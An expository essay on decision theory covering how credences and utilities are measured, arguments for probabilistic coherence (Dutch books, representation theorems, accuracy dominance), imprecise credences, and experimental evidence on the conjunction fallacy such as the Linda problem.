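# Quantifying beliefs and utilities: human difficulty and the idealised Bayesian agent

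## What does it mean to put a number on a belief or a preference?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and values bear on its choices. In its standard form, shared by economists, statisticians and philosophers, a rational agent has a number for how confident it is that each claim is true, and a number for how much it values each outcome. When evidence comes in, the agent revises its confidence by a fixed rule. When it has to choose, it takes the option with the best average value, counting likelier outcomes for more.

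Most people have trouble putting numbers on their beliefs and preferences. A woman may be sure that her brother is more likely than not to move abroad, but have no idea whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.75. She may also doubt that any number could express how much better a job in Leeds would be than a job in Hull. She may be falling short of a sound standard, or there may be nothing in her head for the numbers to measure. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the numbers mean, which depends largely on how anyone could find them out.

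### Credences

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*, starts with an example. It is summer, and he has no students to meet. He is more confident than not that he will go to his office tomorrow, so his credence is above 0.5, but he would not say that he believes he will go.

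Credences are *coherent* when they follow the three rules of probability: no credence is below 0, any logically true claim has a credence of 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences. So someone with coherent credences who has 0.6 in rain tomorrow must have 0.4 in no rain, and cannot think "rain and wind" more probable than "rain".

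Coherent credences need not be accurate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, an agent could be certain that a particular printed sentence rules the universe and still break none of the three rules.

### Bets, urns and scores

Decision theorists use the word *elicitation* for any procedure that gets an agent to reveal a credence or a utility. One such procedure is to offer a bet, and the Italian mathematician de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, even defined degrees of belief by betting rates. A person's fair price for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow, and nothing otherwise, is the price at which she would as readily sell the ticket as buy it. If her fair price is £6, her credence in rain is 6/10, or 0.6, because with that credence the ticket is worth 0.6 × £10 + 0.4 × £0 = £6 to her on average.

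Bets for money measure credence imperfectly, because £10 means more to a pauper than to a millionaire. De Finetti proposed keeping the stakes small, but Frank Ramsey had already pointed out that people may not bother about trifles. Some events also change what the prize is worth. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, and the price he paid for it can hardly have measured his credence. Theorists now usually state the prize in units of value to the person instead of pounds. Titelbaum reports that they also tend to treat betting behaviour as one sign of a credence, and no longer as its definition.

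An urn avoids the problem of money more simply. Suppose it holds 100 balls, some red and the rest white, and somebody will draw one without looking. The woman can choose between two tickets for the same bottle of wine: one wins if it rains tomorrow, the other if the ball is red. She picks the rain ticket when 50 balls are red and the red-ball ticket when 70 are, so her credence in rain is between 0.5 and 0.7. The experimenter keeps changing the number of red balls until the woman does not mind which ticket she gets. If that happens at 60, her credence is 0.6.

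The method relies on people preferring to stake a good prize on the more likely event, an observation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces through the work of the American statistician Leonard Savage. Because both bets offer the same prize, its size doesn't affect the choice, provided that the person wants it and wants it equally in either event. A picnic hamper would be a poor prize for a bet on rain, because it is less useful when it rains. An urn of 100 balls gives only a coarse measurement. For example, the chance that a fair coin lands heads eight times in a row is 1 in 256, which falls between no red balls and one.

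We can also ask people for the number and reward their answers using a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives them the best expected score if they report their true credence. The best known is the Brier score, which comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), written at the US Weather Bureau after more than half a century of argument over how to grade weather forecasts. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out its usual form. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better.

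Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is 0.7 and she is wondering what number *r* to announce. By her own lights there is a 0.7 chance that the penalty will be (1 − *r*)² and a 0.3 chance that it will be *r*². Her expected penalty is therefore

0.7 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.3 × *r*² = 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)².

The right-hand side is smallest when *r* is 0.7. If she announces 0.7 she expects a penalty of 0.21; if she exaggerates to 0.9 she expects 0.25, and if she claims to be certain she expects 0.30. Squaring the gap is essential here. Were the penalty simply the size of the gap, she would expect 0.42 from the honest report and only 0.30 from announcing 1, so the rule would pay her to overstate. (All of this assumes that she wants the lowest expected penalty. A forecaster who cares only about coming first in a contest may have reason to gamble.)

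A long record of forecasts can also be checked for *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives claims a probability of 70%, about 70% of them come true. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who announces 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no useful information. The Brier score is better at revealing this, because she receives a penalty of 0.25 every day, while a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones receives a smaller penalty.

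### Utilities

A *utility* is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. Bentham and Mill used the word for pleasure or happiness, but today's decision theorists mostly use it for a measure of preference, whatever the preference is for. For example, if a person would rather give her money to charity than spend it on dinners, giving it away has a higher utility for her.

Ranking outcomes is fairly easy, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart they are. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She might like Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff, or only slightly more than Amsterdam. The *standard gamble* measures this by offering her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives her Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. The experimenter varies the probability until she is indifferent between the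 two. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of this example, she is indifferent when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the utility of Bangkok must be 0.75, because the lottery is worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0. If she had been indifferent at a much lower probability, Bangkok's utility would have been close to Amsterdam's.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Utilities are like temperatures. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, and neither is more correct. Because the scale is arbitrary, we can't compare two people's utilities without further assumptions. Two travellers might give identical answers to every question about these three cities, even if one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes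 it less than the other two.

### From the numbers to a choice

The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the credence that it will result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose her credence in rain, measured using the urn, is 0.6. We can assign a utility of 0 to her worst outcome, getting wet, and 10 to her best, staying dry with her hands free. Staying dry with the umbrella then has a utility of 5, because she is indifferent between that and a 50–50 gamble on the other two outcomes.

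| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

She should take the umbrella. With these utilities, any credence in rain above 0.5 gives the same answer, so hesitating between 0.6 and 0.75 would not have changed her decision. The distances between her utilities matter more. A second walker ranks the three outcomes in the same order but hates carrying things. He would swap the umbrella for a one-in-three chance of staying dry with free hands and a two-in-three chance of a soaking. For him, taking the umbrella is worth about 3.3 and leaving it is still worth 4, so he should leave it at home.

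These methods of measuring credences and utilities are circular. A bet measures a credence only if the experimenter already knows what the prizes are worth to the person, and a standard gamble measures a utility only if the person's credences match the chances in the lottery. De Finetti derived credences from preferences and took the utilities as given. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern instead derived utilities from preferences among lotteries with known probabilities.

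Ramsey had found a way out in 1926. He started from a claim whose truth the person does not care about in itself, such as how a coin lands. Offer our traveller Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails, or the other way round. She prefers Cardiff, so if she is nevertheless indifferent between the two gambles, her credence in heads must be 1/2. Even gambles on the coin then fix her utilities, since any holiday she finds exactly as good as an even gamble on Cardiff and Amsterdam must lie halfway between them. Once the utilities are in place they give her credence in anything else. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that yields Cardiff if a certain horse wins and Amsterdam if it loses. Her credence that the horse will win is then

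(utility of Bangkok − utility of Amsterdam) / (utility of Cardiff − utility of Amsterdam),

which is 0.75 on the figures above.

Ramsey did not fully prove that this works in general. Savage proved a similar result from different conditions in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and his version has been far more influential. If a person's preferences satisfy Savage's conditions, she can be represented as maximising expected utility with exactly one set of credences and with utilities that are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. The result leaves open whether a rational person must satisfy the conditions.

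### New evidence

Credences also have to change as the agent learns things. The standard rule is that on learning some evidence E, and nothing else, the agent's new credence in a hypothesis H should equal her old credence in H on the supposition that E is true. *Bayes' rule* gives the formula for calculating it:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)].

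P(H) is the *prior*, the credence before the evidence, and the result is the *posterior*. The formula follows from the rules of probability and the definition of conditional probability, but some statisticians and philosophers dispute whether people should always revise their credences this way.

A medical test shows how far the result can be from a first guess. In the example that Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, uses, 1% of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer. The test detects 90% of cancers, but it also gives a positive result for 9% of women who do not have the disease. A woman tests positive. Her probability of cancer is

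0.90 × 0.01 / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0981,

or about 9%. When Gigerenzer put the question to 160 gynaecologists, 60% of them believed that the answer was between 80% and 90%. The sum is easier to follow in whole people. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer and nine of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 test positive as well. That makes 98 positive results, nine of them from women with cancer.

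The test is still useful. A positive result is ten times as likely from a woman with cancer as from a woman without it, so it raises her odds of having cancer tenfold, from 1:99 to 10:99. The odds remain low because they started very low. A second positive result, if its errors were independent of the first, would raise them to 100:99, slightly better than even.

### The ideal agent and its three uses

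An *ideal Bayesian agent* has precise, coherent credences and utilities, updates by Bayes' rule and always maximises expected utility. No human comes close. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of being offered £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic you already accept, so if your credences were coherent, you would be confident of it at once.

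Whether such failures count against the theory depends on its purpose. If it is a norm, an account of how people should reason and choose, then the gynaecologists' answers are no evidence against it, since calling them mistakes already assumes the norm is correct.

If the theory is meant to describe people, it has to fit what they do, and the same answers count against it. But it need not describe how they decide. An economist may offer it as an *as-if model*, to predict behaviour without claiming that anybody carries out the calculations. Even the ideal requires only that the agent choose the option with the highest expected utility, and someone who brushes her teeth out of habit may be doing that without thinking about it.

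The theory can also serve as a design for machines. *Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023) describes how an engineer may simply stipulate utilities that characterise a task and use them to get a machine to perform it. The engineer needs to know whether the machine can do the computation, or approximate it well enough, and whether the stipulated utilities capture what people wanted from the machine. How humans think may not matter unless the machine has to predict or serve them, and nobody has to suppose that the utilities are the machine's own.

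## Why should a rational agent have such numbers at all?

Someone whose credences break the rules of probability may get through life well enough, so anyone who offers the ideal Bayesian agent as a norm needs to explain what is wrong with such credences. Philosophers and economists have mainly given three answers: a bookmaker could take the person's money whatever happened, people with sensible preferences already act as though they had probabilities and utilities, and incoherent credences are further from the truth than they need to be.

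### A sure loss

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.5 in no rain. A ticket that pays £10 if it rains is worth £6 to her, and a ticket that pays £10 if it stays dry is worth £5. A bookmaker sells her both tickets at those prices.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| She pays for the tickets | £11 | £11 |
| She collects | £10 | £10 |
| Result | loses £1 | loses £1 |

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this one, in which a person finds each bet acceptable but is certain to lose overall. If her credences had been 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from her for £9 and collected £10. De Finetti proved that anyone who breaks one of the three rules of probability is open to a Dutch book. Coherent people are safe, because each bet at their own prices has an expected gain of zero, and so does any set of such bets. A set that lost in every case would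 have a negative expected gain.

The Dutch book argument goes back to Ramsey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, he mentioned it only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant it to show.

An obvious reply is that she can decline to bet. She may dislike gambling, or suspect that a stranger offering tickets on the weather has seen a better forecast. She may also buy the rain ticket for £6, then refuse the other at £5 because buying both would guarantee a loss. The bookmaker needs her to value two tickets together at the sum of what she would pay for each alone. People don't value everything that way (a left shoe is worth little without the right one), and a defender of the argument has to explain why bets should be different.

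Alan Hájek (2008) pointed out another difficulty. The woman would sell at her fair prices as readily as buy, so a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for £11 and collect only £10, giving her a sure gain of £1. If being open to a sure loss counts against her credences, being open to a sure gain ought to count in their favour. Hájek repairs the argument by considering all the bets a person finds fair *or better than fair*. Coherent people can then make sure gains too, if offered good enough prices, but only incoherent people can suffer sure losses.

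Even with that repair, incoherence looks like a practical fault. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, objected that the Dutch book argument makes coherence a matter of prudence and doesn't explain why incoherent credences are bad *as opinions about the world*. If there were no bookmakers, the woman's money would be safe, but her opinions about the weather would be no better.

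Some defenders answer that the money only illustrates an inconsistency. The two tickets together pay £10 whatever the weather, yet she values them at £11 when she considers them one at a time. This is a better argument than the threat of losing money. It still assumes that her price for both tickets should equal the sum of her prices for each, and it still infers her credences from her prices, which is legitimate only if she bets as an expected utility maximiser would.

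### From preferences to numbers

Representation theorems start from preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered a person choosing among lotteries with known probabilities, and in the usual modern presentation their theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam.
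- *Continuity*: if she ranks the three cities in that order, some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good for her as Bangkok.
- *Independence*: if she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she also prefers a 30% chance of Cardiff to a 30% chance of Bangkok, provided that the other 70% brings the same thing in both lotteries.

If her preferences satisfy all four, there is a scale of utilities on which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The scale is unique except for its zero and unit. The standard gamble relies on continuity, because without it there might be no probability at which the traveller is indifferent.

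Savage did not assume known probabilities. In his theory, a person chooses between acts, each of which specifies what she gets in every possible state of the world. He kept completeness and transitivity but replaced independence with the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if two acts have the same result when it rains, her preference between them should depend only on what happens when it doesn't. Another axiom requires that if she would rather bet on rain than on a certain horse when the prize is a bottle of wine, she would make the same choice for any other prize she wanted. She must also be able to divide the world into very unlikely events, such as particular sequences of many coin tosses, so that her preferences can determine her credences to any degree of precision.

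Savage assumed that an outcome has the same value in every state. The picnic hamper in the last section, offered as the prize for a bet on rain, violates this assumption because a hamper is worth less when it rains. The standard remedy is to describe the outcome more fully, as "a hamper in sunshine". But Savage's theory then requires preferences about acts that deliver a hamper in sunshine when it rains, and it is hard to know what to think about such acts.

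The argument for the Bayesian norm now seems short. Rational preferences satisfy the axioms, and anyone whose preferences satisfy them can be represented as maximising expected utility with coherent credences. So a rational person has coherent credences and maximises expected utility.

### "Can be represented as" and "has"

As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow, because something can be represented as having features it lacks. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank clerk. Hájek imagines a theory on which spirits live inside you, and you prefer one thing to another when more of the spirits favour it. If your preferences are complete and transitive, this theory can represent them, but nobody would conclude that you have the spirits.

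Meacham and Weisberg also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected utility maximiser, suffers a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler endangered and believes that a certain course of action will endanger her, but he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. His preferences still satisfy the axioms, so a theorist working from them would assign him the credences and utilities he had before the blow, which no longer describe his mind.

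One could object that this is impossible, because anybody with Moriarty's beliefs and desires would have Moriarty's preferences. That may be right, but it is a further assumption about how minds work, which the theorem doesn't include. Meacham and Weisberg's point is that the argument needs such an assumption.

The theorems do not even single out probabilities. Lyle Zynda (2000) considered replacing each credence *p* with 9*p* + 1, so that certainty becomes 10 and impossibility becomes 1. Someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain then has strengths of belief of 6.4 and 4.6. These add up to 11, but it is certain that it will either rain or not, and certainty is only 10, so they break the rules of probability. We can still predict every choice she makes if we change the decision rule to subtract 1 from each strength of belief and divide by 9 before averaging the utilities as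 usual. The uniqueness Savage proved holds only *among probability functions*, and assumes that the person maximises expected utility.

Unlike the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a formula given by Meacham and Weisberg stretches the scale unevenly, turning credences of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 into −1, 0 and 8. The new scale still preserves the order of a person's credences, and with a suitable rule it would fit her preferences too. If all such scales describe the same state of mind, only the order is real. Zynda accepted this conclusion. On his view, someone can think rain more likely than snow, but the claim that she thinks it *much* more likely reflects only our choice of scale.

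Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. You would immediately stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might take a little longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The natural explanation is that the first gap in confidence is large and the second is small. This seems right, and it is a reason to believe that degrees of confidence have sizes as well as an order, but that reason comes from ordinary psychology rather than from the theorems.

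A premise that Meacham and Weisberg, following the philosopher David Christensen, call *Representation Accuracy* would close the gap. The premise is that if a person's preferences can be represented in Savage's way, the credences and utilities in the representation are the ones she has. Meacham and Weisberg pose a dilemma for it. If the premise is an empirical claim, it applies only to people who satisfy all the axioms, and no such person is known. If it is true by definition, anyone who has credences and utilities maximises expected utility automatically, so telling people that they ought to do so would be pointless.

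A more modest conclusion is that a rational person acts *as if* she had the numbers. That may be enough for an economist who wants an as-if model, but it does little to justify the norm, because the argument started from the claim that her preferences should satisfy the axioms.

### A theorem for ordinary people

The usual theorems also apply only to people who are almost perfectly rational. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, tries to cover less rational people by making much weaker assumptions. He considers only simple gambles, which give one prize if a claim is true and another if it is false. He then uses Ramsey's method, which measures a person's credence in the claim by where the value they place on the gamble falls between the values of its two prizes.

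A person can be quite irrational and still have credences of this kind. In one of Elliott's examples, someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim P and 0.25 in "P or Q", which cannot be less likely than P. But a person's credences in a claim and its negation must still add up to 1, so the main theorem does not cover the woman who lost £1 to the bookmaker.

The axiom that Elliott finds least plausible requires perfect consistency across prizes. If an agent values one gamble on a horse three quarters of the way from its worse prize to its better one, she must value every other gamble on that horse three quarters of the way between its prizes too. Elliott shows that without this axiom, her preferences can still confine her credence to a range. If she values one gamble on a claim halfway between its prizes and another only a quarter of the way up, her preferences place her credence somewhere between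 1/4 and 1/2. She may have a precise credence in that range and apply it carelessly, or she may have no precise credence, and we can't tell which from her preferences alone.

This is a real advance on Savage as an account of ordinary people, but it still needs an empirical premise to show that people actually have the credences and utilities it assigns them. The premise is that people come close to maximising expected utility when they face simple gambles. Elliott says this is a matter for experiment, and he thinks the evidence supports it. He also concedes that somebody has to know in advance which claims a person has credences about, since her preferences won't reveal that. He doesn't offer his theorem as a defence of the *norm*, and it isn't one. If anything, it weakens the connection between having credences and having coherent ones.

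### Closer to the truth

Joyce's own argument for coherence rests on accuracy rather than on bets or preferences. A full belief is either true or false, but a credence can be closer to or further from the truth. If it rains, a credence of 0.8 in rain was more accurate than one of 0.6. Joyce holds that a rational person aims for accurate credences, and that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens.

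The Brier score from the last section can serve as the measure of inaccuracy. Compare someone who has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A with someone who has 0.5 in each.

| | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in A, 0.6 in not-A | (0.16 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.26 | (0.36 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.26 |
| 0.5 in A, 0.5 in not-A | (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25 | (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25 |

The first person does worse whatever happens, and she can work this out in advance without knowing anything about A. Decision theorists say that the coherent pair *dominates* hers.

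A graph shows why this always works. The horizontal axis is the credence in A, and the vertical axis is the credence in not-A. The perfectly accurate point is (1, 0) if A is true and (0, 1) if A is false. The coherent pairs, which add up to 1, lie on the straight line between those two points. Any incoherent pair lies off the line, and moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both endpoints. Joyce's example is someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.2. Moving to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers her penalty from 0.10 to 0.09 if A is true, and from 0.50 to 0.49 if it is false.

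De Finetti had already proved the result for scores of this type, although he thought of them as fines in a game. Joyce extended it to every measure of inaccuracy that satisfies certain conditions (listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 7*). For any such measure, each incoherent set of credences has a coherent set that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set. If coherent credences could be dominated too, being dominated would not count against incoherent ones.

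Those conditions matter because some measures of inaccuracy favour absurd opinions over sensible ones. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by the distance between credence and truth, without squaring it. In a race between three evenly matched horses, someone who gives each a 1/3 credence of winning will have a total error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever horse wins. Someone who is certain that each horse will lose will always have a total error of only 1, even though one of them has to win.

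Joyce's conditions exclude plain distance. One of them requires that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate. Patrick Maher (2002) replied that plain distance is a natural measure and that Joyce had given no good reason to reject it. The last section gives a reason to reject it. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain would expect to do better on this measure by moving to 1. A measure that gives people with reasonable credences a reason to abandon them seems bad. But this objection assumes that a coherent credence like 0.7 is reasonable, and a critic of coherence could ask what justifies that assumption.

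Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson (2012) raised a different worry. Suppose the person with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A knows that the chance of A is exactly 0.6. Her credence in A is then right, and her credence in not-A should be 0.4. But moving to 0.6 and 0.4 would make her less accurate if A turned out false, so that pair does not dominate hers. Every coherent pair that dominates hers has a credence in A between 0.49 and 0.51, which conflicts with what she knows about the chance. So she can learn from Joyce's argument that something is wrong with her credences, but if she moves to a pair that dominates them, she will ignore her evidence.

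The accuracy argument is nevertheless the best of the three, because it identifies a fault in the incoherent person's opinions themselves, which remains even if she never bets. But it has no bearing on what she should do. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, notes that Joyce gives no connection between credences and actions, and tries to supply one by deriving rules for preference from Joyce's probabilities. Joyce's argument also concerns people who already have a precise credence in every claim under discussion. Joyce calls this a "useful fiction" and says it is absurd as a description of anyone.

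### Does it have to be one number?

In representation theorems, precision comes largely from the completeness axiom, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Being able to choose is not enough, since the woman with job offers in Leeds and Hull could choose by tossing a coin. Adding £100 a year to the Leeds salary would test whether she is exactly indifferent. If the two jobs were equally good, the extra money should make her prefer Leeds. If she is as torn as before, she neither prefers one job nor is indifferent, so her preferences violate completeness.

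Robert Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, thought completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. He wrote that others were also false of real people, but this one was hard to accept even as a standard. It isn't obvious what mistake the woman is making. Aumann showed that a useful part of the theory still holds without the axiom. We can still assign utilities so that any lottery she prefers to another has the higher expected utility. But a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference, because she may have none between the two lotteries. A common alternative, which Elliott adopts, is to fill in her missing preferences in every consistent way and keep the whole set of resulting utilities.

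Belief can have gaps of the same kind. The chapter *Bounded Rationality* in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an urn of 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. A credence of 1/3 in drawing red seems right. The proportion of green balls could be anything from zero to two thirds, but an ideal Bayesian agent must still have a single credence in drawing green, which by symmetry would probably also be 1/3. Its state of mind would then look the same for both colours, although it knows much more about red.

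Isaac Levi, starting in the 1970s, and later Joyce argued that a set of probabilities, called an *imprecise credence*, often represents such a state better than a single number. Joyce compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise credences. If every member thinks rain is more likely than snow, so does the person, and if they disagree, she has no settled view.

For many decisions this is enough. The walker in the last section, for example, should take her umbrella at every probability between 0.6 and 0.75. If her range had been 0.4 to 0.7, which includes her break-even point of 0.5, the committee would have disagreed. Levi's rule then permits any option that at least one member would rank best. A more cautious rule judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the set.

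Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argued that no such rule is acceptable. He begins with a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It seems ridiculous to demand an exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga demands it anyway, because of two bets on some claim H, which a person receives one straight after the other and knows about in advance:

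- Bet A loses £10 if H is true and wins £15 if H is false.
- Bet B wins £15 if H is true and loses £10 if H is false.

Taking both guarantees a profit of £5, so someone who cares only about money would be foolish to refuse both. If her credence in H is *p*, bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* pounds to her, which is positive when *p* is below 0.6. Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10, which is positive when *p* is above 0.4. Every value of *p* is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so anyone with a single steady credence will take at least one bet. But suppose her credences in H range from 0.3 to 0.7. Each bet is then worth somewhere between −£2.50 and £7.50. Levi's rule allows her to refuse bet A and, a minute later, to refuse bet B, while the cautious rule *requires* her to refuse each.

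The natural reply is that she should choose a plan for both bets together. "Take both" is better than "refuse both" whatever her credence, so no sensible person would plan to refuse both. Elga answers that bet A is gone by the time bet B arrives. Her prospects are then the same as those of someone who was never offered bet A, and it would be odd if only one of them were allowed to refuse bet B. Whether that is odd depends on how far a plan still binds her once part of it is in the past, which philosophers dispute for reasons unrelated to imprecision.

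Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2014) argue that Elga's standards for a sequence of choices are too strict, and that a person with imprecise credences can meet reasonable ones. Sarah Moss (2015) compares such a person to someone who changes her mind. Suppose a woman refuses bet A when her credence is 0.7, and it has fallen to 0.3 by the time she hears about bet B, so she refuses that too. She has missed £5, but each choice made sense when she made it.

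Elga's argument is close to a Dutch book, with a missed profit in place of a loss, and it has the same weakness. Even if refusing both bets is a mistake, the mistake may lie in how the person chooses, which leaves open what her evidence about the stranger's bag supports. His case does show that imprecision creates a practical problem, because anyone who recommends it has to explain how to make a series of decisions without needlessly giving up money. A separate problem is that a set of probabilities has a boundary just as exact as a single number, so a person who cannot say whether her credence is 0.6 or 0.75 will hardly find it easier to say whether her range begins at 0.58 or 0.61.

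### Having no number

Richard Holton goes further in *Intention as a Model for Belief* (2014), doubting that people have anything much like credences at all. He thinks they mostly have plain beliefs, which work like intentions. Once someone has settled that the meeting is on Tuesday, she stops weighing the alternatives and plans around it. When a matter is unsettled, she keeps a few possibilities in mind without grading them. Part of his reason is that minds as limited as ours could not keep a full set of credences up to date.

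If Holton is right, the three arguments don't apply to most people. The bookmaker argument applies only to someone who has a price for each ticket, Savage's only to someone with complete preferences, and Joyce's only to someone with credences to score. At most, they show that *if* you have precise credences, they should be coherent. Showing that a person who has none ought to acquire some would take a further argument, probably a practical one about what she could do with them.

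Holton's claim is hard to accept in its strongest form. People are more confident of some things than of others, and Meacham and Weisberg's example of the aliens suggests that they are sensitive to how much more. Elliott even says that we probably can't remove gradation from our ordinary idea of the mind. But degrees of confidence can be real without being precise. Someone can know that she is far surer of her own name than of rain tomorrow, even if no fact about her settles whether her confidence in rain is 0.6 or 0.75.

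## How consistent and accurate are the probabilities people give?

Psychologists can test probabilities for coherence without knowing anything about the events. Someone who gives "rain and wind" a higher probability than "rain" has contradicted herself. Testing accuracy takes longer, because they have to record what happened and compare it with many predictions. People often fail both tests, but how often depends heavily on the wording of the question, the stakes and how much practice they have had.

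### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to students at the University of British Columbia. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to choose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description can't be more probable than the first. Judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

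Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", in case the students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who is *not* a feminist. In a new group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Tversky and Kahneman also tested 103 hospital doctors. One problem described a woman with a blood clot in her lungs, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the rare symptom plus a typical one as more likely than the rare symptom alone. Nearly all of those asked said they had understood that a patient with one symptom might have others too.

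People commit the conjunction fallacy less often when they are paid for a correct answer or can discuss the question with others. In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) asked 361 students in California the Linda question. Some could earn $4 for the right answer, and some could discuss it in groups of two or three before answering individually.

| Who answered, and how | Share making the error |
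|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman: students choosing the more probable description | 85% |
| Tversky and Kahneman: students choosing which description to bet on | 56% |
| Tversky and Kahneman: graduate students trained in statistics, rating each description | 36% |
| Charness and colleagues: students alone, no reward for being right | 58% |
| Charness and colleagues: students alone, $4 for being right | 33% |
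| Charness and colleagues: students in threes, $4 for being right | 10% |

Charness and colleagues concluded that the fallacy is of no serious concern for economics. That seems premature, because a third of the students who answered alone still got it wrong when they were paid for a correct answer, and money sometimes helps even less. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students picked a sequence and could win $25 if it turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Red-green-red-red-red is a better bet than green-red-green-red-red-red, because the longer sequence contains the shorter one. But 65% of those playing for real money chose the longer sequence, presumably because it has more green.

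Outside the laboratory, people also seldom see the two descriptions side by side. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of events in the following year. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group gave 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. Each analyst saw only one of these descriptions, so comparing answers with a colleague in the same group would not have revealed the inconsistency.

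The Linda result holds up in recent work, but it doesn't extend to every character. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues asked 1,032 people online how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a given description. On average, one group answered 9.9 for bank tellers and another answered 18.8 for bank tellers and feminists. Changing "and feminists" to "and are feminists", to stop anyone reading "and" as "or", made no difference. The same participants read about James, a rebellious son of bohemian parents who went to Asia to learn crafts. They estimated that 18.4 in 100 people like him were Republicans and 15.2 were Republicans and artists, so there was no fallacy.

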